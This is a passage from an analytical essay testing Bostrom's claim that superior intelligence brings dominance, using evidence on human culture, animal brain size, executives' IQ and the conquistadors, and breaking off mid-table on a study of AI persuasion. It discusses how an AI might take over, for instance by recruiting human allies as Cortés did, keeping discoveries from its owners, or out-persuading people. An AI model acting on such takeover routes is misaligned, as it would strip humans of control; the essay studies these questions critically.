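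These examples are mostly about surviving in a habitat. Human power over other species and other people has increasingly come from technologies such as vaccines and nuclear weapons, which depend on people who understand them well. Understanding may therefore matter more to human control than it did to the spread of foragers across the world. But scientists rely on culture too, since they learned nearly everything they know from other people.

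Intelligence and culture are also hard to separate as causes, because each affected the evolution of the other. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes an ape ancestor that was already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture for its tools. Its descendants came to depend on culture far more, and evolved a longer childhood. If the individuals who learned best gained the most from culture, natural selection would have favoured better brains, which could then support more culture.

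### Young children compared with apes

Henrich's examples compare people with other people, but Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared people with apes. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but had not yet learned to read or gone to school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following a person's gaze or working out what someone was trying to do.

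The children should have led by about the same amount on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans evolved special skills for learning from others. The table gives the average proportion of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
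| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. When they had to use a stick to reach a reward, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23 per cent of the children. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people later surpass apes at mathematics and science largely because, as children, they are so good at learning what others in their society know.

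Much of the social gap comes from the social learning task, which consisted of only three trials. On the other two social scores, the children average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49 per cent, a clear but much smaller lead. Within the physical tests, the children did better than the chimpanzees on all three causality tasks that did not require using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case, which would be closer to Pinker's view than to their own.

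The study also compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. A two-year-old's brain still has a lot of growing to do. Some of the later human advantage in physical reasoning may come from that growth rather than from culture, and a test of toddlers cannot separate the two. *The origins of human cumulative culture*, a later review, reports that researchers have found most of the social skills in other species to some degree. It argues that humans evolved stronger versions because they already depended on culture. On that view, the skills that Herrmann and colleagues measured are partly a result of cumulative culture as well as a cause of it.

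The experiment still creates a problem for Bostrom's first premise, that humans are dominant because of their general intelligence. Children already learn from others far better than any ape at an age when they show little sign of greater general intelligence.

### Grace on the clever newcomer

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts applies this view of human success to machines. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's intelligence, including that of everyone who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, instant messaging and a society that can coordinate millions of people. Grace says that human-level intelligence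 without any of this gets you "nearly nothing".

Grace concludes that a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person would not automatically be more powerful than humanity. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. She argues that people who expect a slightly superhuman machine to quickly invent slightly superhuman weapons are comparing it with one person instead of the whole project, which puts them off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. And since any individual adds almost nothing to the technology they use, someone twice as intelligent as everyone else could buy a larger share of the technology available to everyone, but would not get technology that is twice as good.

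A machine would also need society's permission to use its resources. People's power depends on having jobs, money, legal rights and others who listen to them, and humans may decide not to give machines much of this. A company that sells an AI's work will normally keep the proceeds. Because employers cannot be sure what goals a more independent system would pursue, they may also prefer people who use simpler AI tools. Grace expects such tools to keep raising the standard that independent systems have to beat. An AI that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an AI image generator in late 2022.

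Grace makes clear that most of this applies to machines around or moderately above the human level. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is far above that level, and it can be a collective as large as any research project. Grace says that a group of AI systems together more capable than a large number of people could make great progress. She gives a strong reason to doubt that the first machine to outthink a person could overpower everyone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a very large population of such machines could.

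### Machines that have culture too

The obvious reply is that machines can acquire human culture. Franklin's men could not look up how to hunt seals, but developers train AI systems on an enormous share of human writing. Grace accepts that AI systems would probably absorb information and coordinate better than people. She even thinks these systems may be in a stronger position if humans succeeded through culture than if they succeeded through individual intelligence.

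Machines could have a particular advantage in copying. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that culture becomes much more useful as copying becomes more reliable. If each learner has a probability *p* of acquiring a skill correctly, and the skill dies out at the first failure, it will on average take

1/(1 − p)

attempts to reach that failure. At 90 per cent reliability a chain lasts 10 attempts on average, at 95 per cent it lasts 20, and at 99 per cent it lasts 100. As *p* approaches 1, the length grows without limit. A program can copy itself almost perfectly, so a population of AI systems need never lose a skill the way the Polar Inuit lost the kayak.

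Perfect copying also has a drawback. The Greenland hunters improved Reimer's rudder because they copied it badly, and a population of identical programs would copy its mistakes as exactly as its skills. Boyd and colleagues point out that people who rely on copying also pass on harmful beliefs. Machines would therefore need a way to try variations and find out which worked, and outside software this would require the slow experiments that Kelly describes.

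The written record is also incomplete. Grace notes that people learn habits by living among others, and that a factory contains the results of much intellectual work that its owner could not describe. The Fijian taboos would be hard to reconstruct from people's explanations of them, and Amundsen learned from the Netsilik in person. AI systems could also learn by watching and practising, as Grace acknowledges, but only if people let them into the places where the work happens.

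If good techniques can emerge from copying and recombination without much understanding, as the cultural niche account implies, a large population of machines might improve its technology even if no single machine was brilliant. Bostrom's billion synchronised copies would then be dangerous at a lower level of intelligence than his comparison with gorillas suggests.

Nate Soares of MIRI responded on Twitter to Grace's doubts about whether machines could overpower humanity, saying that ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". Ribosomes are the structures in cells that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. He seems to mean that nature already contains molecular machinery far better than anything people can build, and that people lack it mainly because they do not know how to design it. A good enough thinker could therefore gain enormous power from knowledge that no human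 society has.

Ribosomes are good evidence that technology could go far beyond its present level, but weaker evidence that thinking alone would get it there, because evolution produced them by trial and error, keeping the variations that worked. That process is closer to how Boyd and colleagues explain the Inuit bow than to how Pinker explains a trap. A machine might replace most of this trial and error with calculation, but Soares's example does not show how much it could replace. The example also does not refute Grace's point that the makers of an AI may own whatever the AI discovers.

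### Evolution was not trying to produce culture

Bostrom also uses the evolution of humans from apes to argue that small improvements in a mind can have enormous effects. Others have used the same history to predict a very fast *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) disputes this in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to accumulate culture, do science or design technology. A chimpanzee's success depends mostly on other things, so evolution could go millions of years without making a simple change that would greatly improve these abilities. Even in humans, knowledge benefits the group much more than the individual who passes it on, and selection acts mainly on individuals.

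A process that selects for one trait can change other traits abruptly. Developers, unlike evolution, select AI systems for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily than human power did. If he is right, the leap from apes to humans is a poor guide to how suddenly machines would improve.

Ngo accepts that this is plausible but doubts that it is enough. He considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

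- Culture is not very useful to animals that lack other human skills (40 per cent).
- Culture would have been useful to them, but evolution did not select for it directly (45 per cent).
- The skills that culture requires are too complex for such animals to evolve (15 per cent).

Only the second explanation supports Christiano. If either of the others is correct, culture becomes valuable or possible only once a mind has certain other abilities, and an AI might also improve suddenly when it acquires them. Ngo adds that developers can overlook simple ideas too, as when AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. He gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement.

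A commenter on his post replied that the developers' cleverness doesn't matter, because even developers as clumsy as evolution would select AI systems for usefulness, and evolution never selected chimpanzees for that. This is a good defence of Christiano as long as developers can measure usefulness. Ngo's best answer is that they often cannot, and may train a system on whatever is easiest to measure, hoping that more valuable abilities will follow. Those abilities could then appear as suddenly as culture did.

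Christiano's argument is about the speed of progress and gives little reason for comfort about where progress leads. He says that humans "have now taken over the world", and Ngo notes that the steady progress Christiano expects would still be much faster than most people predict. If evolution produced culture almost by accident, developers who deliberately select for the relevant skills might produce more of them. Quintin Pope points out in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that when most animals die, everything they learned is lost, whereas humans pass on some of what they learn. AI systems inherit what humans took thousands of generations to collect, so they would not need to repeat the leap from apes to humans.

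### Which ability matters

The evidence from the Arctic and from the tests of children and apes is strong enough to require a change in Bostrom's first premise. Individual intelligence was probably necessary for human dominance, but people became powerful by accumulating and sharing knowledge. His third premise therefore requires machines to become better than human societies at this, not just better than individual humans at solving problems. A single brilliant machine without access to tools, laboratories or willing helpers would fall short of that much higher standard. But nothing about culture prevents machines from meeting it, and exact copying gives them an advantage that no human society has had. So for a large population of AI systems, the cultural account mainly changes which ability matters, from solving problems individually to accumulating and sharing knowledge.

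The argument from shared culture also weakens the comparison with gorillas because people can use what machines discover, whereas gorillas could never use human culture, however long they lived beside it. People don't need to fully understand a discovery to use it. They have long used chillies to protect meat from bacteria, for example, including when nobody knew that bacteria existed. As long as AI systems' discoveries go to the people who own or employ them, human power grows along with the machines' knowledge. Grace thinks this would normally happen, since a moderately superhuman AI would have no more reason to build up a private stock of technology than a household has today. Humans would be in a position more like that of gorillas if AI systems began to keep their discoveries to themselves, or if people could no longer use those discoveries without the machines.

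## Do more intelligent species do better?

Beyond humans and apes, biologists have compared hundreds of species to see whether those with bigger brains live longer, settle new places more easily or face a lower risk of extinction. The results are mixed. Bigger brains seem to help individual animals survive, but they also slow reproduction, which makes many mammal species more vulnerable to extinction. None of these studies measures control over other species, the subject of Bostrom's first premise.

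### What relative brain size measures

Nobody has an intelligence test that works on hundreds of species, so researchers use brains as a stand-in. Large animals have large brains whether or not they are clever, so most studies use *relative brain size*, which compares an animal's brain with what one would expect for its body. Researchers fit a line through the data for many species,

log(expected brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass)

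and then see how far each species lies above or below it. In one of their analyses of mammals, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, estimated the slope *b* at 0.667. With that slope, a mammal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as heavy. If the smaller animal is exactly on the line and the larger one's brain is six times as heavy, the larger one has a brain 50 per cent bigger than expected.

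Relative brain size has some support as a measure of intelligence, since bats and primates with larger brains tend to behave more flexibly. But it is a crude measure, because an animal that fattens up for winter has a smaller relative brain size until spring. Brains of the same weight can also contain very different numbers of neurons. *Bird brains*, a commentary on studies of bird cognition, reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size.

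Relative brain size may be the wrong measure of intelligence. Sol and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Deaner and colleagues, who found that overall brain size predicts the cognitive ability of non-human primates better than relative brain size does. Across all mammals, though, overall brain size mostly reflects body size, so neither measure is reliable for comparing the intelligence of a deer and a monkey.

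### Longer lives and new homes

According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks because it helps an animal find new ways to deal with unfamiliar problems, such as a food shortage or a new predator. If so, larger-brained animals should have lower death rates. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) tested this with records of adult deaths in 303 wild populations of 224 bird species, from the tropics to the polar regions. Species with larger brains for their body size did have lower death rates. These rates vary widely between species. About half of all spruce grouse die in an average year, compared with about 10 per cent of cockatoos, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007).

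Grouse and cockatoos differ in much more than their brains, so the researchers used a statistical model that accounted for how closely species were related and the region where each population lived. They had to estimate brain size for 40 species from close relatives, but leaving those species out did not change the conclusions.

Later studies mostly agree. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) found that larger-brained birds had longer maximum lifespans in a sample of 384 species. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* reports the same pattern within one order of birds. *Slowly but Surely* reports that the young of larger-brained primates are more likely to reach adulthood, even though they start breeding later and so have more time to die first. Brain size has about twice as strong an effect on their survival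 as body mass.

These are all correlations, and the cause could run the other way. An animal that lives a long time has longer to use what it learns, so long life may favour the evolution of a larger brain. Animals can also cope with a difficult environment in other ways. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that large-brained birds are unusually common in cold, seasonal places, but grouse live there all year round without large brains.

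Brain size may matter within a species too. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports on a study of pygmy owls and 486 small birds over two winters in Finland. The birds the owls caught had skulls 2 to 7 per cent smaller than other birds' skulls, but only when the risk of attack was high. This result, one of the few about a contest between species, suggests that a bigger brain can help an animal escape. However, the smaller-brained birds may have been caught because they were in worse condition, since a poor diet early in life can stunt the brain.

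Moving animals somewhere unfamiliar tests more directly whether they can cope with new problems. People have done this with mammals for centuries, and Sol and colleagues used the records in their 2008 study. They counted an introduction as a success if it produced a lasting population outside the species' native range, either on an island or in a mainland state or country. They left out introductions from the previous 20 years because it was too early to judge them. For the 66 species with known brain sizes, 343 of 446 introductions succeeded (elsewhere the paper gives the total as 443).

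Species with larger brains relative to their body size succeeded more often. If relative brain size made no difference, a relationship this strong would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time. That figure fell to about 0.5 per cent once the researchers allowed for the number of animals released and the variety of habitats each species used. The number released was the strongest predictor. Overall brain mass did not predict success, which weakens the evidence that intelligence helped if Deaner and colleagues are right that overall mass is the better guide to intelligence, at least among primates.

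The benefit may not extend to other animals. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species that found no effect of relative brain size. With so few species, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

Large brains did help introduced mammals, but about three-quarters of the mammal introductions succeeded, so brains improved odds that were already good. A species can also succeed without being in control. Deer of the genus *Cervus*, the most frequently introduced group, have established themselves in many new places, but people chose the places and shipped the deer there.

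### The price of a large brain

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses nearly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Growing an organ that needs so much energy takes time and food that a mother could otherwise use to have more young.

The best evidence that larger brains themselves have disadvantages comes from an experiment on guppies. In 2013 Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding some lines for larger brains relative to body size and others for smaller ones. After two generations, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at a learning task involving numbers. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, and their lines produced 19 per cent fewer offspring.

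The experimenters chose which fish would breed, so they could be confident that selection for large brains had led to the drop in offspring. That is much harder to establish by comparing wild species. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies. Large brains may involve different trade-offs in different species, and she wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

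A later experiment put fish from these lines into streams with predators. Larger brains helped the females survive but not the males. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* suggests that selection for larger brains had also made the males more colourful, and that being easier for predators to see cancelled out the benefit.

Among wild mammals, the disadvantage of a large brain appears to be serious. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) studied 474 species, scored from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered) using the Red List, the standard international register of threatened species. The study used *path analysis*, which separates a direct link between two things from a link that runs through something else. For example, a large brain might make extinction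 less likely by helping animals adapt, but more likely by slowing reproduction.

They found evidence only for the second effect. Mammals with larger brains for their size have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. Long pregnancies and late weaning are associated with a higher risk of extinction. A simpler analysis by a researcher named Abelson also found that species with larger brains for their size were more likely to be endangered, especially if they were small (Stanford News, *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*).

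Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no direct effect of brain size in the full sample, but their estimate was very imprecise. The estimated effect was 0.41, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.07 to 2.11, where a positive number means more risk. A larger brain could therefore substantially reduce risk or substantially increase it. The effect of late weaning was 0.51, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81. So the study gives good evidence that slow reproduction increases risk, but it leaves open whether intelligence offers some protection. Among primates, larger brains went with greater risk even after the researchers allowed for slow reproduction.

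### Why longer lives can go with greater danger

A species can have a low death rate and still be easy to wipe out. Suppose a slow-breeding species loses 10 per cent of its population each year and adds 12 per cent through births, while a fast-breeding species loses 50 per cent and adds 60 per cent. Both are growing. If hunters then kill an extra 5 per cent of each population every year, the fast breeder still grows by 5 per cent a year, but the slow breeder shrinks by 3 per cent, even though its members still live much longer on average.

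This seems to be happening to many mammals. Hunting or other direct exploitation threatened 228 of the 474 species, and among those 228, species with long pregnancies and late weaning were at greater risk. Among another 40 species that faced habitat loss but no direct exploitation, the researchers found no relationship between reproductive traits and risk, although they could easily have missed one in such a small sample.

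Klotz, who argues that intelligence may be harmful in the long run, sees a paradox in a trait that protects the individual but endangers the species. But he bases this on the 2007 study of birds and the 2016 study of mammals, and the two groups differ in whether large brains endanger the species. According to Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, large brains do not seem to raise the risk of extinction in birds. They suggest that this is because, in species whose chicks hatch helpless, the mother has help raising them, so a large brain need not mean fewer young. The Harvard Gazette quotes Louis Lefebvre, who co-wrote the 2007 study, as saying that small-brained birds in England were declining faster than their larger-brained relatives. Parrots may be an exception, since long-lived species are more often threatened.

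The mammal study also describes a world in which humans cause most of the threats. *Slowly but Surely* argues that larger-brained primates and birds tend to have more stable populations, which should make extinction less likely. A large brain could therefore have protected a species for millions of years, then put it at greater risk once people with guns arrived.

This fits Bostrom's comparison with gorillas quite well. Primates are among the most intelligent animals, and their intelligence has done little to protect them from a far more powerful species. But the study takes human power as given, so it can show what happens to apes when humans hunt them, but not whether intelligence, culture or something else gave humans the power to do so.

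### What survived the mass extinctions

If intelligence helps animals cope with new problems, one might expect more intelligent species to have done better in sudden global catastrophes. The most familiar catastrophe came at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck and about 76 per cent of species died out, including all dinosaurs except birds.

In Klotz's summary of the research, the survivors tended to be small, eat a broad diet, and burrow or live in water. Tree-dwelling mammals did worse than other mammals. Across mass extinctions, the most consistent advantage was a wide geographic range, since a group that lives in many places is less likely to lose all of them. Small, unspecialised animals also did best in the even worse Permian–Triassic extinction 252 million years ago, which killed about 81 per cent of marine species.

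Klotz says that none of the research he reviews lists brain size among the factors that helped species survive the end of the Cretaceous, and he calls its absence "independently telling". The absence would be evidence that brain size didn't matter if researchers had compared the brains of victims and survivors and found no difference. But Klotz cites no study that did this, so brain size may be missing only because nobody tested it.

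Testing it would be difficult. Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers estimate their size from the space inside the skull. They would need well-preserved skulls from many species that died out and many that survived. They would also have to separate the effect of brain size from that of body size. Large animals fared badly and had larger brains than small ones, so a simple comparison would make large brains look harmful even if brain size made no difference. To avoid this, researchers could compare animals of similar size, diet and habitat that differed in relative brain size.

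Mammal brains became larger after the Cretaceous extinction, as mammals spread into habitats that the dinosaurs had left empty. Klotz takes this to mean that intelligence helps species exploit new opportunities more than it helps them survive a disaster, which would agree with the results for introduced mammals. However, no animal alive at the time could have predicted an asteroid impact or stored food for the dark years after one, so these extinctions cannot show how a species capable of planning would have fared.

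### The other large-brained humans

The closest comparisons for *Homo sapiens* are extinct human species. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, made complex tools and hunted large animals, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago. *Homo erectus* had a smaller brain and lasted well over a million years, several times as long as our species has existed.

Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals vanished. There may have been too few Neanderthals to survive a run of bad luck or a change in climate, or modern humans may have outcompeted them. The two species also interbred, so modern humans partly absorbed the Neanderthals. If competition was the main cause, brain size did not decide the outcome, because both species had brains of similar size. Modern humans may have had larger social networks or better tools, or their brains may have worked differently in ways that cannot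 be seen from skulls.

Our own ancestors may have come close to extinction too. Some geneticists have inferred from the DNA of living people that the ancestral population fell to little more than a thousand breeding adults around 900,000 years ago and stayed very small for a long time. Others argue that the method can produce this pattern without a collapse. These ancestors already had larger brains than any living ape, so if the collapse was real, their larger brains had not made them secure.

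The survival of our lineage is also weaker evidence for the value of intelligence than it looks. If our ancestors had died out, we would not be here to observe it, so we could only find that they survived, whether through intelligence or luck.

### Four groups and four measures

Whether more intelligent species do better depends heavily on what counts as doing well. The table compares four groups of organisms, from cyanobacteria, which are single-celled and live by photosynthesis, to humans.

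| | Duration | Total mass, as carbon | Range | Control over other species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | 2.7 to 3.5 billion years | Probably more than humans | Seas, fresh water and land worldwide | None |
| Ants | Over 100 million years | Within about a factor of ten of humans | Nearly all land except Antarctica | Some species farm fungi or tend aphids |
| Gorillas | About 10 million years since the split from the human line | A few thousand tonnes | Forests of equatorial Africa | Very little |
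| Humans | About 300,000 years | About 60 million tonnes | Every continent | Extensive |

These masses are rough estimates. Eight billion people at an average of 50 kilograms weigh 400 million tonnes, of which about 15 per cent, or 60 million tonnes, is carbon. The same calculation for 300,000 gorillas at 100 kilograms each gives 4,500 tonnes of carbon. Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that all bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, a figure that Klotz cites. Cyanobacteria would contain more carbon than humanity even if they accounted for only one-thousandth of the bacterial total.

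Ranked by duration, the order is cyanobacteria, ants, gorillas, humans, which is the reverse of their order by intelligence. Cyanobacteria also come first by mass, but gorillas come last, far behind ants. Cyanobacteria and humans both do well on range, and gorillas are again last. Humans are clearly first only on control, and even there the rest of the order doesn't follow intelligence, since an ant colony that grows fungus arguably has more control over another species than any gorilla does.

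The durations are less comparable than they look. *Homo sapiens* is one species, while ants are a family of more than ten thousand species and cyanobacteria are a much larger group. Boudry and Friederich date the split between humans and gorillas to about 10 million years ago, and counting from that split, the two lines are equally old. Every living thing belongs to a lineage that goes back to the origin of life, so a group's age depends on where one chooses to start counting. Klotz's comparison between humans and horseshoe crabs has the same problem, because his 450 million years cover a series of related species.

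A species' total mass can grow even as its members' brains shrink. Livestock have multiplied under human care, although domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors.

Bostrom's argument depends only on the last column. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, but they have no control over other species. Fungus-growing ants show that natural selection can produce something like farming without general intelligence. But an ant cannot decide to raise something else instead, or to protect a species that its colony has driven out. The control that matters for Bostrom's argument includes being able to make such choices about a great many species, and humans are the only clear example.

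### How much one example can show

A single example is some evidence, but how much depends on what it is counted as an example of. Laplace's rule for coins of unknown bias illustrates this. If the question is how often a species with human-level intelligence gains control over others, there has been one success and no failures, so the rule gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 0 + 2), or 2/3, up from 1/2 with no evidence. Now suppose the question is about large-brained animals in general, and that ten other groups, such as elephants, dolphins and the great apes, count as failures. The rule then gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 10 + 2), or about 15 per cent. Bostrom's supporters prefer the first way of counting and Davis prefers something like the second, but we cannot tell from the human example which is right.

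One example also cannot separate causes that occur together, as intelligence, hands, language and culture do in humans. Take two theories. Theory A says that greatly superior intelligence is enough for control, while theory B says that it is enough only in combination with hands, language and culture. Bayes' rule shows how the evidence *E* should change the odds between them:

P(A given E)/P(B given E) = [P(E given A)/P(E given B)] × [P(A)/P(B)]

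If *E* is the fact that humans gained control, both theories predict it equally well. The fraction in the first square brackets is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should still think so after considering *E*.

Evidence from other animals can shift the odds between the theories a little. Dolphins have large brains but no hands, and they control very little. Theory B predicts this. Theory A predicts it only if dolphins are not intelligent enough for the theory to apply to them. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that they are should give the evidence a probability of 1/2 under A and 1 under B. If the theories started out equally likely, the evidence lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3. But a defender of Bostrom can say that dolphins are obviously far from intelligent enough, in which case the evidence changes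 almost nothing. Biologists cannot settle that dispute because nobody has a good measure of intelligence across species.

More studies like these also would not settle whether a superintelligence would dominate humanity. Sol, Gonzalez-Voyer and their colleagues compare animals whose brains are somewhat larger or smaller than expected, and they measure survival, settlement and extinction. Even if brain size perfectly predicted these outcomes in birds, we could infer little about a mind as far beyond humans as Bostrom imagines. Breeding more intelligent guppies would not help much, because no fish in the experiment could have gained control of another species.

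A second species that had gained control on its own, preferably without hands or without culture, would help answer the question. Biologists could also look for a species that had human intelligence and every other human trait but one, and see whether it still gained control. Neanderthals are the nearest candidates, but they left no written records, and researchers do not know how their minds differed from ours. Comparing animals can still rule out the crudest version of Bostrom's first premise, that any large lead in intelligence brings control, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but do not control them. Whether a large lead over humans would bring control remains unknown from these comparisons.

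## Does more intelligence bring more power in human affairs?

People also differ in intelligence, and unlike guppies or gorillas, they compete for political office, money and territory. Their careers and conquests are therefore closer to the power Bostrom has in mind than anything in the studies of animal brains. Researchers can now also observe what AI systems achieve when they outperform people at a mental task.

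### Leaders, executives and high earners

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Many of the samples covered a narrower range of intelligence than the whole population, which understates the correlation, and correcting for this raised it to 0.27. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in leadership that intelligence accounts for, about 4 to 7 per cent. Part of the correlation may come from people assuming that leaders are clever, since it was stronger when researchers relied on other people's impressions of someone's intelligence than when they used written tests.

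Very high intelligence may even make leaders less effective. Fradera (2017) describes a study that found signs of this among 379 mid-level leaders in private companies, whose average IQ was 111.

Sweden has unusually good data on this question because its army used to test nearly every man at about age 18. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017) matched the results for 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, with assets of at least $1.3 billion, was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He was also in the top 0.1 per cent for income, so his income was far more exceptional than his intelligence.

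The army also rated the men's non-cognitive ability, roughly their character and social skills, which predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent on a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. But men in managerial jobs who had a better combination than this and did not run a large company in those seven years outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that came with the job. Men who had founded their companies scored slightly lower than those who ran companies outside family control.

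In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) found that cognitive ability and pay rose together over most of the pay range among 59,000 Swedish men. Above €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between occupations such as accountant, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and social background probably explain much of who reaches the top.

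The levelling off is disputed. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship between ability and earnings becomes steeper near the top, whether one looks at the earnings of people with a given ability or the ability of people with given earnings.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a slightly cleverer agent would rise to the top of human society. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because the studies cover only a small range of intelligence. With a correlation of 0.27, a person one standard deviation above average in intelligence is on average 0.27 standard deviations above average in leadership. Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 would be about 424 standard deviations above average. If the relationship were a straight line, the AI would be 114 standard deviations above average as a leader. That number is meaningless,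 because researchers disagree about whether the line bends up or down even among high-earning Swedes, and they have no data far beyond the human range.

People in these studies also live under laws that stop clever people from taking what they want, and many may not want power. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the most intelligent people decide that a chief executive's pay isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to seek resources whatever its final goal, so the careers of people who would rather do something else may understate how much power intelligence could bring it. But a Swedish executive with an IQ of 114 has a legal identity, colleagues and decades of contacts, none of which a machine would have at the start.

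### The conquistadors

Small groups have sometimes overthrown much larger societies. Kokotajlo (2020) uses three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI might do the same, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and other ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, thousands of miles from home.

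Kokotajlo was answering the view that an agent could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined, or grew much faster than them for a time. He pointed to the conquistadors, who began with a tiny share of the world's resources. He said that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

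Historians often attribute much of the Spaniards' success to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and had wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command by the time Cortés returned to attack the city. An epidemic had probably also killed an Inca emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war that was barely over when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo himself says that local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. He accepts that both empires were in disarray but thinks such disarray is fairly common. In his view, what mattered was that the invaders could find local factions willing to help them bring down the main power.

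Afonso's case helps Kokotajlo's argument because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But Afonso won much less, controlling ports and sea routes rather than large inland populations.

Kokotajlo also chose three successes, but estimating how often a small force wins requires counting the failures too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four members of his expedition reached Mexico alive.

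Nobody has shown that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. The Spaniards had ships, steel, horses, resistance to smallpox and experience of earlier conquests in the Caribbean. As in the story of Franklin and the Netsilik, both groups had the same kind of brain, and the conquest of Mexico fits the view that power comes from accumulated knowledge better than the view that it comes from individual intelligence.

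Cortés's conquest does support the reply that a machine short of resources could acquire more, since he gained nearly all of his army after he landed. But he could do so only because the Tlaxcalans and others had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and he had something to offer them. A machine that tried the same thing would need to find people who expected to gain from its victory.

### AI against expert persuaders

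Finding allies takes persuasion, and social manipulation is one of Bostrom's six superpowers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

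| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
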